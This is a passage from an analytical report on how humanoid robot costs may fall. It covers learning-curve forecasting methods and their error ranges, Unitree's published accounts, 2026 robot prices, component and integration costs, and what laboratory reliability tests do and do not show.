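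It is also unclear which robots to count in cumulative production. A maker of humanoids may learn from its rivals' robots, from industrial arms or only from its own production line. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this problem for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Even with the same learning rate, cost projections differed materially depending on whether experience was assumed to spread between regions and between types of electrolyser.

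A forecaster who distrusts any single learning rate can instead calculate the rate needed to reach a target cost, as *Market Integration Pathways for Enhanced Geothermal Systems in Europe* (2025) does. If manufacturers have built 100,000 humanoid robots at $100,000 each, reaching $20,000 by the millionth robot would take a learning rate of 38%, which would be exceptional. Reaching it by the ten-millionth would take 22%, close to the rate for solar panels, and reaching it by the hundred-millionth would take 15%, which would be fairly ordinary.

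### How well such forecasts have done

Because nobody can check a forecast for 2035 yet, researchers test forecasting methods on past data, which they call hindcasting. For example, they can fit a curve using only the data available in 1980 and compare its forecast for 1990 with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas by using earlier data to predict later, already known costs for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law was the most accurate, but only slightly more so than a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year regardless of how much is produced. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the paper left it out of the final comparison.

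Errors grew with the length of the forecast. For example, using data that ended in 2009, the team forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times for 2030. These ranges show only the expected size of the error, so the true cost could easily fall outside them.

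Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how fast forecast errors should grow with time and tested it on 53 technologies. They extrapolated yearly cost trends, without production data, to make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of costs. The errors grew much as the formula predicted, though at the longest horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of test on Wright's law with 51 products and again found errors of about the expected size.

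Their formula for the uncertainty of a forecast is short enough to use by hand:

V ≈ 1.37 · σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

V is the variance of the forecast error, measured on the logarithm of the cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of year-to-year changes in the data. σ is the typical size of a yearly deviation from the trend, so a σ of 0.1 means that cost usually ends the year within about 10% of the level expected from the trend. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by e^(1.96√V) gives the lower and upper ends of a range that should contain the true cost 95% of the time.

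The two terms in brackets represent different sources of error. The first, τ, reflects yearly surprises, which add up over time. The second, τ²/m, reflects error in estimating the trend from past data. If the true trend is 5 percentage points a year slower than the estimate, the forecast gets further from the truth every year. More data reduces the second error but not the first. The factor of 1.37 accounts for the tendency of one year's surprise to carry over into the next.

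### The range for a robot

Suppose that total production doubles every year and the learning rate is 20%. For Todd's $100,000 humanoid, the formula's central forecast for seven years ahead is then $21,000. The size of the yearly surprises, σ, has to be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, and their fitted line gives a σ of about 0.19 at this speed.

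With 30 years of past prices, which nobody has for a general-purpose robot, the 95% range would run from about $5,900 to $75,000. With five yearly changes, the range runs from $3,500 to $124,000, and the robot has about a one in four chance of still costing more than $40,000. Estimating σ from those five changes as well would widen the range to between about $1,700 and $260,000, with the top more than twice today's assumed price.

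Even these ranges are too narrow for predicting a date. In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues used the actual figures for later production, which a forecaster would have to guess. Their data came mostly from published experience curves, which rarely cover products that failed early. They also used prices where they could not get costs. The two can diverge for years if a company sells below cost to win customers, as a robot maker with patient investors might.

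Their results also suggest that Todd's 20% is a defensible guess, but the past cases do not rule out 10% or 35%. They think the old rule of thumb that costs fall by 20% per doubling almost certainly reflects which products people happened to study first. Their estimates imply learning rates from 5% for wind turbines to more than 80% for milk, with a median of 34%. The highest figures mean little, since the total amount of milk ever produced would take about a century to double at the growth rate in the data. For solar panels and black-and-white televisions, which are more like robots, the rate was about 23%.

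A learning rate can also change over time. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching cargo into space, finds that Wright's law fits the record almost perfectly, but its statistical test suggests that around 2010 costs began to fall faster with each doubling. A forecaster who had fitted the curve to earlier launches would have expected costs to fall more slowly. If a robot maker found a much simpler way to build a hand, the learning rate for humanoids could rise too.

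### Curves or experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) collected experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies and produced their own from Wright's law and Moore's law. They then checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally narrower, suggesting that the experts were overconfident. This finding matters for robots because the data on them are so thin that a forecaster might prefer to ask experts what robots will cost.

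Both approaches generally overestimated costs. According to a summary by the research centre CMCC, the central forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers warn against generalising from this result, because the test covered at most ten years and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together. Policies that favoured clean energy probably helped several of the technologies at once.

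Experts may be better at forecasting a new product's costs if they are asked easier questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each buyer needs it customised. Researchers then look up the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind turbines and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

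Nobody appears to have applied the method to humanoids, but it would probably give a mixed answer. A humanoid is complicated, which usually slows learning because a change to one part forces changes to others. But a factory can make thousands of identical copies, which usually speeds learning. Integrating a robot into a particular workplace is much more like custom work, so integration costs may fall more slowly than the price of the machine.

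### Does making more robots make them cheaper?

Wright's law describes a correlation between cost and total production, but lower costs could cause higher production instead of resulting from it. If a product gets cheaper for a reason unrelated to production experience, people buy more of it, and a graph of cost against total production slopes down even if nobody has learned anything from producing it.

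A second possibility is that cost and production follow separate trends. Solar panels fell in price by about 12% a year while their cumulative production grew by about 32% a year, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.38, the exponent b in Wright's law for solar panels. Two unconnected trends at these rates would produce the same curve. Nagy and colleagues found little difference between Wright's law and Moore's law because production had grown steadily in nearly all their cases, so they could not tell whether costs depended on production or on time.

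The Second World War provides a better test, because military need, not falling prices, determined how many tanks and aircraft the United States ordered. Output also rose steeply and then dropped, rather than following a smooth trend. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity and cost data on more than 500 military products. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and about half to progress that would have happened anyway.

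The evidence from individual cases was more mixed. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked in September 1943 and fell sharply the next spring, yet the hours of labour per car continued to fall, as we would expect if experience matters. But a study of Boeing's Seattle bomber plant found that productivity stopped growing once output was cut back. Economists long treated the Liberty cargo ships as a classic case of workers learning on the job, until better data showed that most of the improvement came from additional equipment.

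How much a production boom would lower the cost of robots depends on whether experience causes costs to fall. Suppose the 20% learning rate came from a period when total production doubled every two years, and production now starts to double every year. If experience caused the whole fall in cost, a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost $21,000 after seven years. If costs were falling for other reasons, the boom would make no difference and the robot would cost $46,000. An even split, as in the war, gives $31,000. A company or government that subsidises early robots to bring prices down should therefore expect some effect, but perhaps much less than Wright's law implies. With an even split, prices would also keep falling if sales were weak.

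### When the product keeps changing

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied how manufacturers got better at building a fixed design, and did not consider new designs. Humanoid designs change every year, so a graph of their prices can mislead. Unitree's $4,500 R1 would look like spectacular progress next to a $100,000 factory humanoid, although the standard R1 has no dexterous hands. A price graph can just as easily hide progress. If next year's robot costs the same as this year's but works twice as fast, the graph is flat even though the cost of the work has nearly halved.

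Solar forecasters avoid much of this trouble by measuring dollars per watt. The closest equivalent for robots is the cost per human-equivalent hour, but that depends on the job, and no one has a long record of it for any job. Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty with televisions, which improved greatly over the years. They kept such products in their data because removing every doubtful case would have left very little, and their forecasts still had some value. Someone forecasting robot costs could reasonably accept similar flaws in the data, provided that the robots being compared can at least do the same work.

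Other products never got much cheaper. Farmer and Lafond first collected data on 66 technologies, but left 13 out of their tests because those showed no statistically significant improvement. The price of coal has gone up and down for 150 years without a lasting trend. Electricity from nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive, and for decades American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three.

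Unlike coal mines or nuclear plants, robots are small, and factories can build them in large numbers and change the design often. Meng and colleagues found that the models forecast lower costs in 2030 for energy technologies made up of many small units. But mass production alone does not guarantee a steep curve. The 13 failures include an ordinary kitchen gas range, whose price fell by only about 1% a year over two decades.

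### Parts that are already cheap

Humanoids use many parts, such as electric motors, bearings and batteries, that manufacturers have already made in enormous numbers for other products. Even a boom in robots might therefore add little to the cumulative production of these parts.

Mature parts, whose total production barely grows as more robots are built, can change a forecast considerably. If a robot costs $100,000 and its whole cost falls 20% with each doubling of total robot production, it will cost about $21,000 after seven doublings. If half of the original cost is in mature parts, that half stays at about $50,000 while the other half falls at the same rate to about $10,500. The robot then costs roughly $60,000, nearly three times as much.

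That example probably exaggerates the problem, since an old part can still be expensive if manufacturers make the version robots need only in small batches. A robot maker that orders a million identical joints may get a much lower price even if the motor inside has hardly changed. Engineers can also replace a costly part or design the robot to do without it. Forecasters of energy costs have often underestimated how far costs could fall. A summary of *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that standard models systematically overestimated the costs of renewable technologies, and real costs later fell below the minimums some modellers had assumed.

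A better forecast would therefore give each group of parts its own starting total and learning rate. That requires a bill of materials (a list of a robot's parts and their costs) and an estimate of how many of each part the world already makes.

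## What robots cost now, and what the price includes

The experience curves in the last section started from a price of $100,000 per humanoid. That starting price is uncertain, because humanoids in 2026 were priced from $1,500 to more than $130,000. The cheapest models can do far less than the most expensive ones, and most advertised prices leave out much of what it costs to put a robot to work.

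### Prices in 2026

China has the cheapest models. Humanoids there typically sold for several hundred thousand yuan a few years ago, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), but Noetix now sells its Bumi for 9,998 yuan. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* puts foreign robots comparable to Unitree's smaller models at $30,000 to more than $130,000. Humanoids built for factory work can cost even more. The estimate Edwards reported was several hundred thousand dollars.

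Some home robots are cheaper than that. PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) describes the Isaac 1, a robot for laundry and tidying that Weave Robotics opened for orders in July. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) covers the Voxel, a two-legged home robot from the New York startup Tuesday Labs. Its projected price of $20,000 is uncertain because deliveries will start in 2028 at the earliest and the hardware still needs a major redesign.

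The table leaves out the Voxel and converts Chinese prices at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Robot | Price | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | $1,500 | Consumer humanoid | China Daily |
| Unitree R1 | from $4,000 in China | Standard version has no dexterous hands | China Daily |
| Booster K1 | from $4,400 | Consumer humanoid | China Daily |
| Weave Isaac 1 | $7,999 or $449 a month | Home robot | PYMNTS |
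| Unitree G1 | from $12,500 | Mid-sized humanoid | Yicai Global |
| Astribot T1 | from $13,200 | Industrial humanoid | China Daily |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 or $499 a month | Home humanoid, remotely operated at first | Mielnik |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | 1.8 metres tall, battery lasts about three hours | Newsroom America |
| Leju Kuavo | $45,300 (2025 average) | Humanoid series | China Daily |

Most of these are starting prices, and buyers often pay more. Unitree's main humanoid in 2025 was the G1, but its humanoids sold for about $24,500 on average, nearly twice the G1's starting price. Some customers bought the larger, more expensive H1, and others probably chose G1 versions with better hands or software.

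The monthly fees may be a better guide to what a working home robot costs, because the company has to keep the robot running. A NEO subscriber pays the full purchase price in 40 months, and an Isaac 1 subscriber in 18. The robot in the earlier home example did the equivalent of about 14 hours of human work a month. If these robots did the same, a subscription would cost about $36 per human-equivalent hour for NEO and $33 for the Isaac 1, even though the Isaac 1 is 60% cheaper to buy.

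NEO's fee may also have to cover human labour. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. At $20 an hour, 25 hours of an operator's time would use up the whole monthly fee, but the robot in the home example runs about 60 hours a month. Unless the robot soon does most of its work alone, 1X would have to find cheaper operators, limit their hours or lose money on each subscriber.

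### Why Unitree's average price fell

The table uses figures from Unitree's unusually detailed accounts, published in the prospectus for its stock-market listing (宇树科技, *招股说明书*, 2026). Cost per robot is total production cost divided by the number of robots sold. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production costs.

| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
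| Number sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price | $87,300 | $38,300 | $24,500 |
| Average production cost | $10,800 | $11,800 | $9,000 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |

The average price fell by 72% in two years, but the production cost fell by only 16%. Unitree warns against comparing 2023 with later years, because it sold only five early H1s that year, when hardly anyone else offered a humanoid. Between 2024 and 2025, the price fell by about $13,800 and the production cost by about $2,800, so cheaper production explains only about a fifth of that drop. The rest reduced Unitree's gross profit on each robot.

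Unitree says the average price fell partly because the G1, which is smaller and cheaper to make than the H1, became its best-selling model. It also cut prices in 2025 as more competitors entered the market. The price of a full-size humanoid fell less than the average price did, but the accounts don't show how much less.

Unitree's overall gross margin rose while its humanoids were getting cheaper, but the margin on humanoids fell. The overall margin rose because robot dogs became more profitable and because humanoids, which still had a higher margin than the dogs, grew from 28% to 52% of sales. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, cites the rising overall margin and falling humanoid prices as a sign of a real cost advantage. Unitree does have one, since humanoids and dogs share some parts, but the falling prices are weak evidence that it is growing.

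Unitree's robot dogs show the opposite pattern. Between 2023 and 2025, their average price fell by 21%, from about $5,600 to $4,500, while their production cost fell by 39%, to about $1,900. A forecaster who judged Unitree's progress by its prices would have overestimated it for humanoids and underestimated it for dogs.

These accounts also give a first, very rough estimate of the learning rate. Unitree's total humanoid sales rose from 417 at the end of 2024 to 5,632 a year later, nearly four doublings, and the production cost fell by about 7% with each doubling. If experience with robot dogs counts too, the total since 2022 only tripled and the learning rate is about 15%. Both figures mix real savings with the switch to a smaller robot, and one year's change is far too little data for a forecast.

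Even if Unitree gave up its entire gross profit, its average humanoid would still sell for $9,000. To lower the price further, it would have to make its robots more cheaply or sell simpler ones.

### Cheaper arms on wheels

Mobile manipulators have a longer price history. The research company Willow Garage sold the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, for almost $500,000, and about a decade later Hello Robot sold the one-armed Stretch for $20,000. *YOR* (Anjaria, Erciyes et al., 2026) presents a two-armed design that other laboratories can build for $9,250 in parts.

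Better software made part of this saving possible. An arm that follows a fixed path has to be precise, but one guided by camera images of its hand can correct small errors as it moves. Anjaria and colleagues argue that this kind of learned control, along with cheap, compact actuators, has reduced how precise hardware must be for coarse tasks. Progress in AI can therefore lower a robot's price as well as improve its skills. An experience curve based only on production would leave out this effect on price.

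YOR's $9,250 is the cost of its parts, so it isn't directly comparable to the price of a finished robot. Two arms account for $5,000 and four motorised wheel units for $2,500, leaving $1,750 for everything else. The laboratory assembles the machine itself and has no warranty. Four Chinese robot makers that Unitree compares itself with had an average gross margin of 44% in 2025. At that margin, a company would have to charge about $16,600 even if parts were its only production cost. Two-armed commercial robots with similar features cost more still, at nearly ten times as much as YOR.

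YOR also has limits that would matter in a factory. Its designers restrict it to a quarter of a metre per second for safety, and its lift, which comes from a standing desk, takes 18 seconds to travel its full height. Manufacturers typically test such lifts for more than 10,000 cycles. A robot that used its lift once a minute for two shifts a day would reach 10,000 cycles in 11 days, while a home robot that used it 50 times a day would take more than six months. The lift might well last much longer than 10,000 cycles.

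Designers can make even cheaper robots by giving up more. Anjaria and colleagues call XLeRobot, which researchers can also build themselves, "impressively low-cost", but say its reach, payload and durability restrict its use for real tasks. Such robots are useful for research, where a breakdown wastes an afternoon, but their prices are a poor guide to the cost of a machine that has to work every day for three years.

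### The parts of a humanoid

Materials made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, labour 8% and factory overheads 10%. These figures include robot dogs, and Unitree says materials are an even larger share for humanoids. Automating the assembly line would save little, so most further savings have to come from the parts.

The largest expense is usually the actuators, the units that move the joints. Each one combines a motor, a reducer (a gearbox that makes the motor's rotation slower and stronger) and control electronics. Hernández Dalas cites a McKinsey estimate that actuators typically make up 40% to 60% of a humanoid's bill of materials. If that holds for Unitree's average humanoid, its actuators cost roughly $3,000 to $4,400 in materials. In a robot with 30 joints, that would be $100 to $150 per joint. YOR's arms, which a laboratory buys at retail, cost more than $400 per joint.

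Actuators became cheaper partly because engineers redesigned them. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, explain that older electric motors turned fast but weakly, so they needed large gear reductions. The gears added friction and made the joints stiff, so a hard step could damage them, and the robot needed extra sensors or springs to control its force. Hydraulic joints were powerful but leaked and were expensive to maintain. Many newer robots, including Unitree's, use wide, flat motors with much less gearing. These robots can estimate the force at a joint from the motor's current accurately enough to need no separate force sensor.

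Changes like this are hard to predict from an experience curve, because they remove parts instead of making the same parts more cheaply. They also don't solve the problem of wear. A leading Chinese supplier of reducers quotes a working life of more than 10,000 hours, which is two and a half years at two shifts a day. In their calculations, Seba and colleagues and Voigt and Haddadin assumed that a whole robot would last 20,000 hours.

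A humanoid's computer, sensors and battery are harder to price. An English translation of an earlier version of the prospectus (saranormous, 2026) shows Unitree's purchases for all products, grouped by material. In the first nine months of 2025, mechanical parts accounted for 48% of this spending, electronic parts such as chips and circuit boards for 25%, and electrical goods such as wiring and batteries for 22%. Motors, reducers and laser sensors are not listed separately because Unitree makes them itself from these materials.

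Battery life can add costs beyond a robot's price. The H2 runs for about three hours, so a factory that wanted it to work an eight-hour shift would have to buy spare batteries, schedule charging breaks or buy more than one robot.

China's supply chain helps explain the low prices of its robots. Guo Tao, a researcher at a Chinese consultancy, told China Daily that suppliers to electric-car makers can provide more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and reducers. Robot makers in other countries can buy many of the same parts, but they may pay more for shipping and tariffs and wait longer for each new version.

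Building a robot in China isn't enough to make it cheap, however. If Leju's overall gross margin of 41% also applies to its Kuavo humanoids, each one costs about $27,000 to produce, three times Unitree's average. Leju's main product is a full-size robot, and the company sells far fewer robots than Unitree does. The gap between Unitree's prices and foreign companies' prices therefore reflects size, production volume and profit margins as well as the cost of Chinese parts.

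### Hands

A dexterous hand needs many small joints in very little space, and it touches everything the robot handles. Manufacturers can save a lot by leaving it out. Unitree sells the standard R1 without dexterous hands, and the Voxel's planned grippers have only one joint each.

At the other extreme is NEO. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Робот NEO от 1X получил новые суперчувствительные кисти с 25 степенями свободы* that each of its latest hands has 25 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and can position itself to within 0.2 millimetres. Unitree's H2 has 31 degrees of freedom in its entire body. Adding two hands like NEO's would bring the total to about 81, although designers can link some joints so that one motor moves several.

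Tendons, thin cables that pull on the joints, move NEO's fingers. Vargas notes that the hands are also water-resistant. In their review of legged robots, Frey and colleagues warn that tendon drives still have problems with manufacturing, durability and control, and that touch-sensitive skin has been adopted slowly, partly because it wears out. They are discussing robot bodies in general, so 1X may have solved some of these problems for its hands. A demonstration can't show whether it has, because wear appears only after months of use.

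How long a robot's hands last can matter as much as their price. If a pair costs $4,000 and lasts 1,000 running hours, it adds $4 to the cost of each running hour, or more than $8 per human-equivalent hour at the speed and quality of the earlier factory example. A pair that cost the same but lasted 4,000 running hours would add only about $2 per human-equivalent hour. A forecaster would need to know both price and lifespan, because hands with a lower purchase price could cost more per hour of use.

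### From the robot to a working installation

A factory that buys a conventional industrial robot also has to pay for grippers, fences, fixtures and custom programming. Mason estimates that the complete system costs several times as much as the arm alone. Much of the extra cost is engineering labour, which doesn't get cheaper just because manufacturers make more arms.

The earlier factory example used an installed cost of $60,000. If the robot accounts for $25,000 of that and integration for $35,000, halving the robot's price lowers the installed cost by only 21%. The cost per human-equivalent hour falls from $22 to $20, which is less than halving the integration cost would save.

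General-purpose robots could reduce integration costs. Their makers hope that a humanoid will use the same shelves, tools and doors as a person and learn a new job from instructions or a few demonstrations. If so, integration could shrink to a few days of training, and the price of the robot would matter much more. But a humanoid that still needs a fenced area, parts in fixed positions and an engineer for every new task would lose most of its advantage over a cheaper robot arm.

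### What could push prices up

Parts can become more expensive even while manufacturers get better at building robots. Electronics made up about a quarter of Unitree's spending on materials. If shortages doubled the price of every electronic part, including memory chips, Unitree's production costs would rise by about 20%. This would add $1,800 to the cost of its average humanoid, which earned a gross profit of $15,500 in 2025. Unitree could absorb this increase, but a company that already sells close to cost would have to raise its prices.

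Trade restrictions can have a larger effect on buyers. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that customers outside China provided 44% of Unitree's main sales revenue in 2025, and that Unitree warns changes in American tariffs could hurt these sales. If Unitree passed on a 25% tariff on the full price of an H2, the buyer would pay about $7,500 more, nearly as much as Unitree spends to make its average humanoid. Chinese limits on exports of magnets, which electric motors need, would raise costs for manufacturers abroad. Both restrictions would widen the gap between what Chinese and American buyers pay.

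Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026), an analysis of Unitree's latest results, calculates that the company's overall gross margin fell from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 51% in the third. If selling prices stayed the same, production costs must have risen by about 19%. If costs stayed the same, prices must have fallen by about 16%. A shift towards less profitable models could also explain the drop. Rising costs would be bad news for buyers and falling prices would be good news, but a company-wide margin can't show which happened.

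Software may push prices up for longer. Unitree spent 19% of its revenue on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, up from less than 9% in 2025. According to Z Finance, most of the additional money went to AI models, computing, research staff and new products. This spending isn't counted as a production cost, but customers eventually have to pay for it. If sales grow, the research and development cost per robot could fall quickly because the spending would be spread over more robots.

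### Why analysts disagree about the average

The research firm IDTechEx forecasts that the average price of a humanoid will fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, or about 17% a year, according to Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030*. Unitree's humanoids cost an average of $38,300 in 2024. In 2025 they averaged $24,500, already well below the forecast for 2030.

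The forecast could still be right, because an average price depends on which robots an analyst counts and how. Suppose one company sells 9,000 small humanoids at $20,000 and another sells 1,000 factory models at $130,000. The average price per robot sold is $31,000, but the average of the two models' prices is $75,000. Some analysts may also leave out robots they regard as toys or research tools, or use list prices instead of what customers paid.

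The choice of average matters more as cheap models spread. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, according to figures from the data firm GGII cited by China Daily, and Unitree's sales were equal to more than a third of that total. An average price that counts every robot equally therefore depends heavily on Unitree, which mostly sells a mid-sized model. William Blair's estimate of $100,000 for a humanoid today is more plausible for a full-size factory robot.

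Cost estimates and price forecasts also measure different things. Unitree's humanoids cost $9,000 to produce and sold for $24,500, so a cost figure and a price figure for the same robots could differ by a factor of nearly three and both be correct. If a company sells below cost, the price is the lower figure, and it might rise again.

IDTechEx itself warns that payback periods will not shorten as fast as prices fall. A more useful forecast would specify the robot, for example one with two dexterous hands that can lift ten kilograms and work 10,000 hours before a major repair. The average price of all humanoids could fall to $10,000 by 2030 because many more people bought small ones like the Bumi, even if a robot that can do a warehouse job still cost the same.

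## Tests of what robots can do

The break-even formula depends on the robot's price, but also on how fast it works, how much of its work is acceptable and how often a person has to step in. Laboratory tests are the main source for these last three numbers. In 2026, robots succeeded 99% of the time in some tests and 13% in others, so a forecaster has to look closely at what each test involved.

### Eleven tasks and their grades

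Rivière and Denain published a broad assessment for Epoch AI in February 2026. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape, judged its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and gave the task one of five grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking goods of varying weight and fragility |
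| Pilot deployment | Real use in a few places or for limited purposes | None |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task works in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
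| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

Only one of the eleven tasks had reached commercial use. By contrast, all three navigation tasks in the survey had reached at least the pilot stage.

The grades depend partly on how strictly the survey defines each task. Robots had already grilled meat and made a sandwich, but the survey still ranks cooking at the bottom, partly because its definition requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

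Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse-picking robots are more than 99% reliable and may reach 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed and calls a person for the rare item it can't handle, but it can move only a short distance and works in an area without people.

Laundry robots do well on easy items. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans, which took the robot at least ten times as long as they take a person. A robot from DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. It reportedly worked at 60% of human speed. At that rate a person would take about a minute per napkin, which is surprising unless the fold was elaborate.

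Inserting a key is harder for robots because the key has to enter a narrow slot at the right angle. Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to open a lockbox and a door. Its success rate averaged about 52% across the set of challenges that included the door. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests its makers had trained it on those particular locks.

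### Better results and harder tests

Two months after the survey, the robotics company Generalist announced that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success, against 64% for its previous model and 19% for models trained from scratch. These figures match the averages across the three tasks for which it published full comparisons: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models. But Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some other tasks.

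Other tests try models on new robots and tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from other robots. It succeeded as often as experienced human operators did on their first attempt with the same arms. The company also told a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, without having collected any demonstrations of that task. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step.

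In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a newer model succeeded 59% of the time after seeing a task once, and 83% after training on five minutes of data. The ten tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model meant to control a robot's whole body, down to the fingertips.

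Robots do much worse in a demanding test run by academics. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot models on 18 tasks with real robots, including plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack. The best model succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials, while human experts steering the same kinds of robot succeeded every time. In simulation, the best of 30 models succeeded 8.8% of the time and human experts 76%. Robots seem to do about as badly at household tasks, failing at roughly 88% of them according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

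The gap between 99% and 13% has several causes. Generalist chose which tasks to publish and tuned its model for each one, while Chen and colleagues chose tasks that would expose weaknesses. Their test also did not include the newest commercial models, such as π0.7 and GEN-1. The winner, π0.5, is a Physical Intelligence model from April 2025. Companies may choose not to enter because the verified ranking requires them to release their models and code.

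A factory with one suitable job may get results closer to Generalist's, since engineers can tune the robot for that job. RoboDojo is probably a better guide to how robots would perform in homes, where they would face many awkward tasks that nobody had prepared them for. Even the leading companies expect to adapt their models. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence invites customers to upload their own data and tune a model for each application. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying real-world applications "are not easy".

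### What a success rate means at work

Failures compound over the steps of a job. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, the job succeeds only 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 99% of the time.

Failures also add up over a shift. A robot that does 100 operations an hour with 99% success fails about once an hour. The table shows what this means for supervision, assuming a person who costs $30 an hour takes two minutes to fix each failure and loses no time between robots.

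| Success per operation | Failures per hour | Robots per supervisor | Supervision cost per running hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 6 | $5.00 |
| 99% | 1 | 30 | $1.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 300 | $0.10 |

Raising reliability from 95% to 99% saves $4 an hour, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves only another 90 cents. The last improvement therefore matters most where failures break things or where nobody is nearby to help. Suppose a home robot does 60 operations a day while its owner is out. At 99% reliability, it will fail at least once on 45% of days, and may then stay stopped until the owner returns. At 99.9%, it will fail on about one day in 17.

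These calculations assume that the robot can't correct its own mistakes. If it notices each failure and tries once more, with the same chance of success, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75%. Ten steps in a row then succeed about 98% of the time instead of 60%. Noticing failures and retrying can thus cut a step's failure rate twentyfold, provided that the first attempt didn't break anything.

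Many robot models are bad at recovering from mistakes. Chen and colleagues saw models fail to line up a key and try to insert it anyway. Generalist's GEN-1 did better in its demonstrations. When it knocked a washer out of its grip, it put the washer down and picked it up again, or used its other hand. A forecaster would therefore want to know how many times per hour of work a person had to intervene, which a success rate alone doesn't show.

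### How little a demonstration proves

A robot that performs a task 100 times without failing may still have a failure rate of about 3%. A robot with that failure rate has a just under 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 trials without failing. As a rule of thumb, n successes in a row rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95% confidence.

By this rule, Generalist's run of 86 T-shirts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.5%, and its run of 200 boxes with a rate of up to 1.5%. Only its run of 1,800 packed blocks rules out a rate above 0.2%. To show 99.9% reliability, a company would need about 3,000 successes in a row, which would take 50 hours at one a minute. A change to the software or the workplace could then make the result out of date.

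The rule also assumes that the company reports every run. A robot with a 3% failure rate that does 20 runs of 100 attempts each has a 62% chance of completing at least one run without a failure. If the company films all 20 and releases only the best, viewers learn very little about how often the robot fails.

Research papers usually rely on far fewer trials. If a robot succeeds 18 times out of 20, its true success rate could be from 68% to 99%. These ranges apply only to the conditions tested. Chen and colleagues repeated some simulated tasks with different backgrounds, different lighting and up to 25 extra objects on the table. The model with the best average score in ordinary scenes fell from 22 points out of 100 to less than 2.

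### Why the trend is hard to extend

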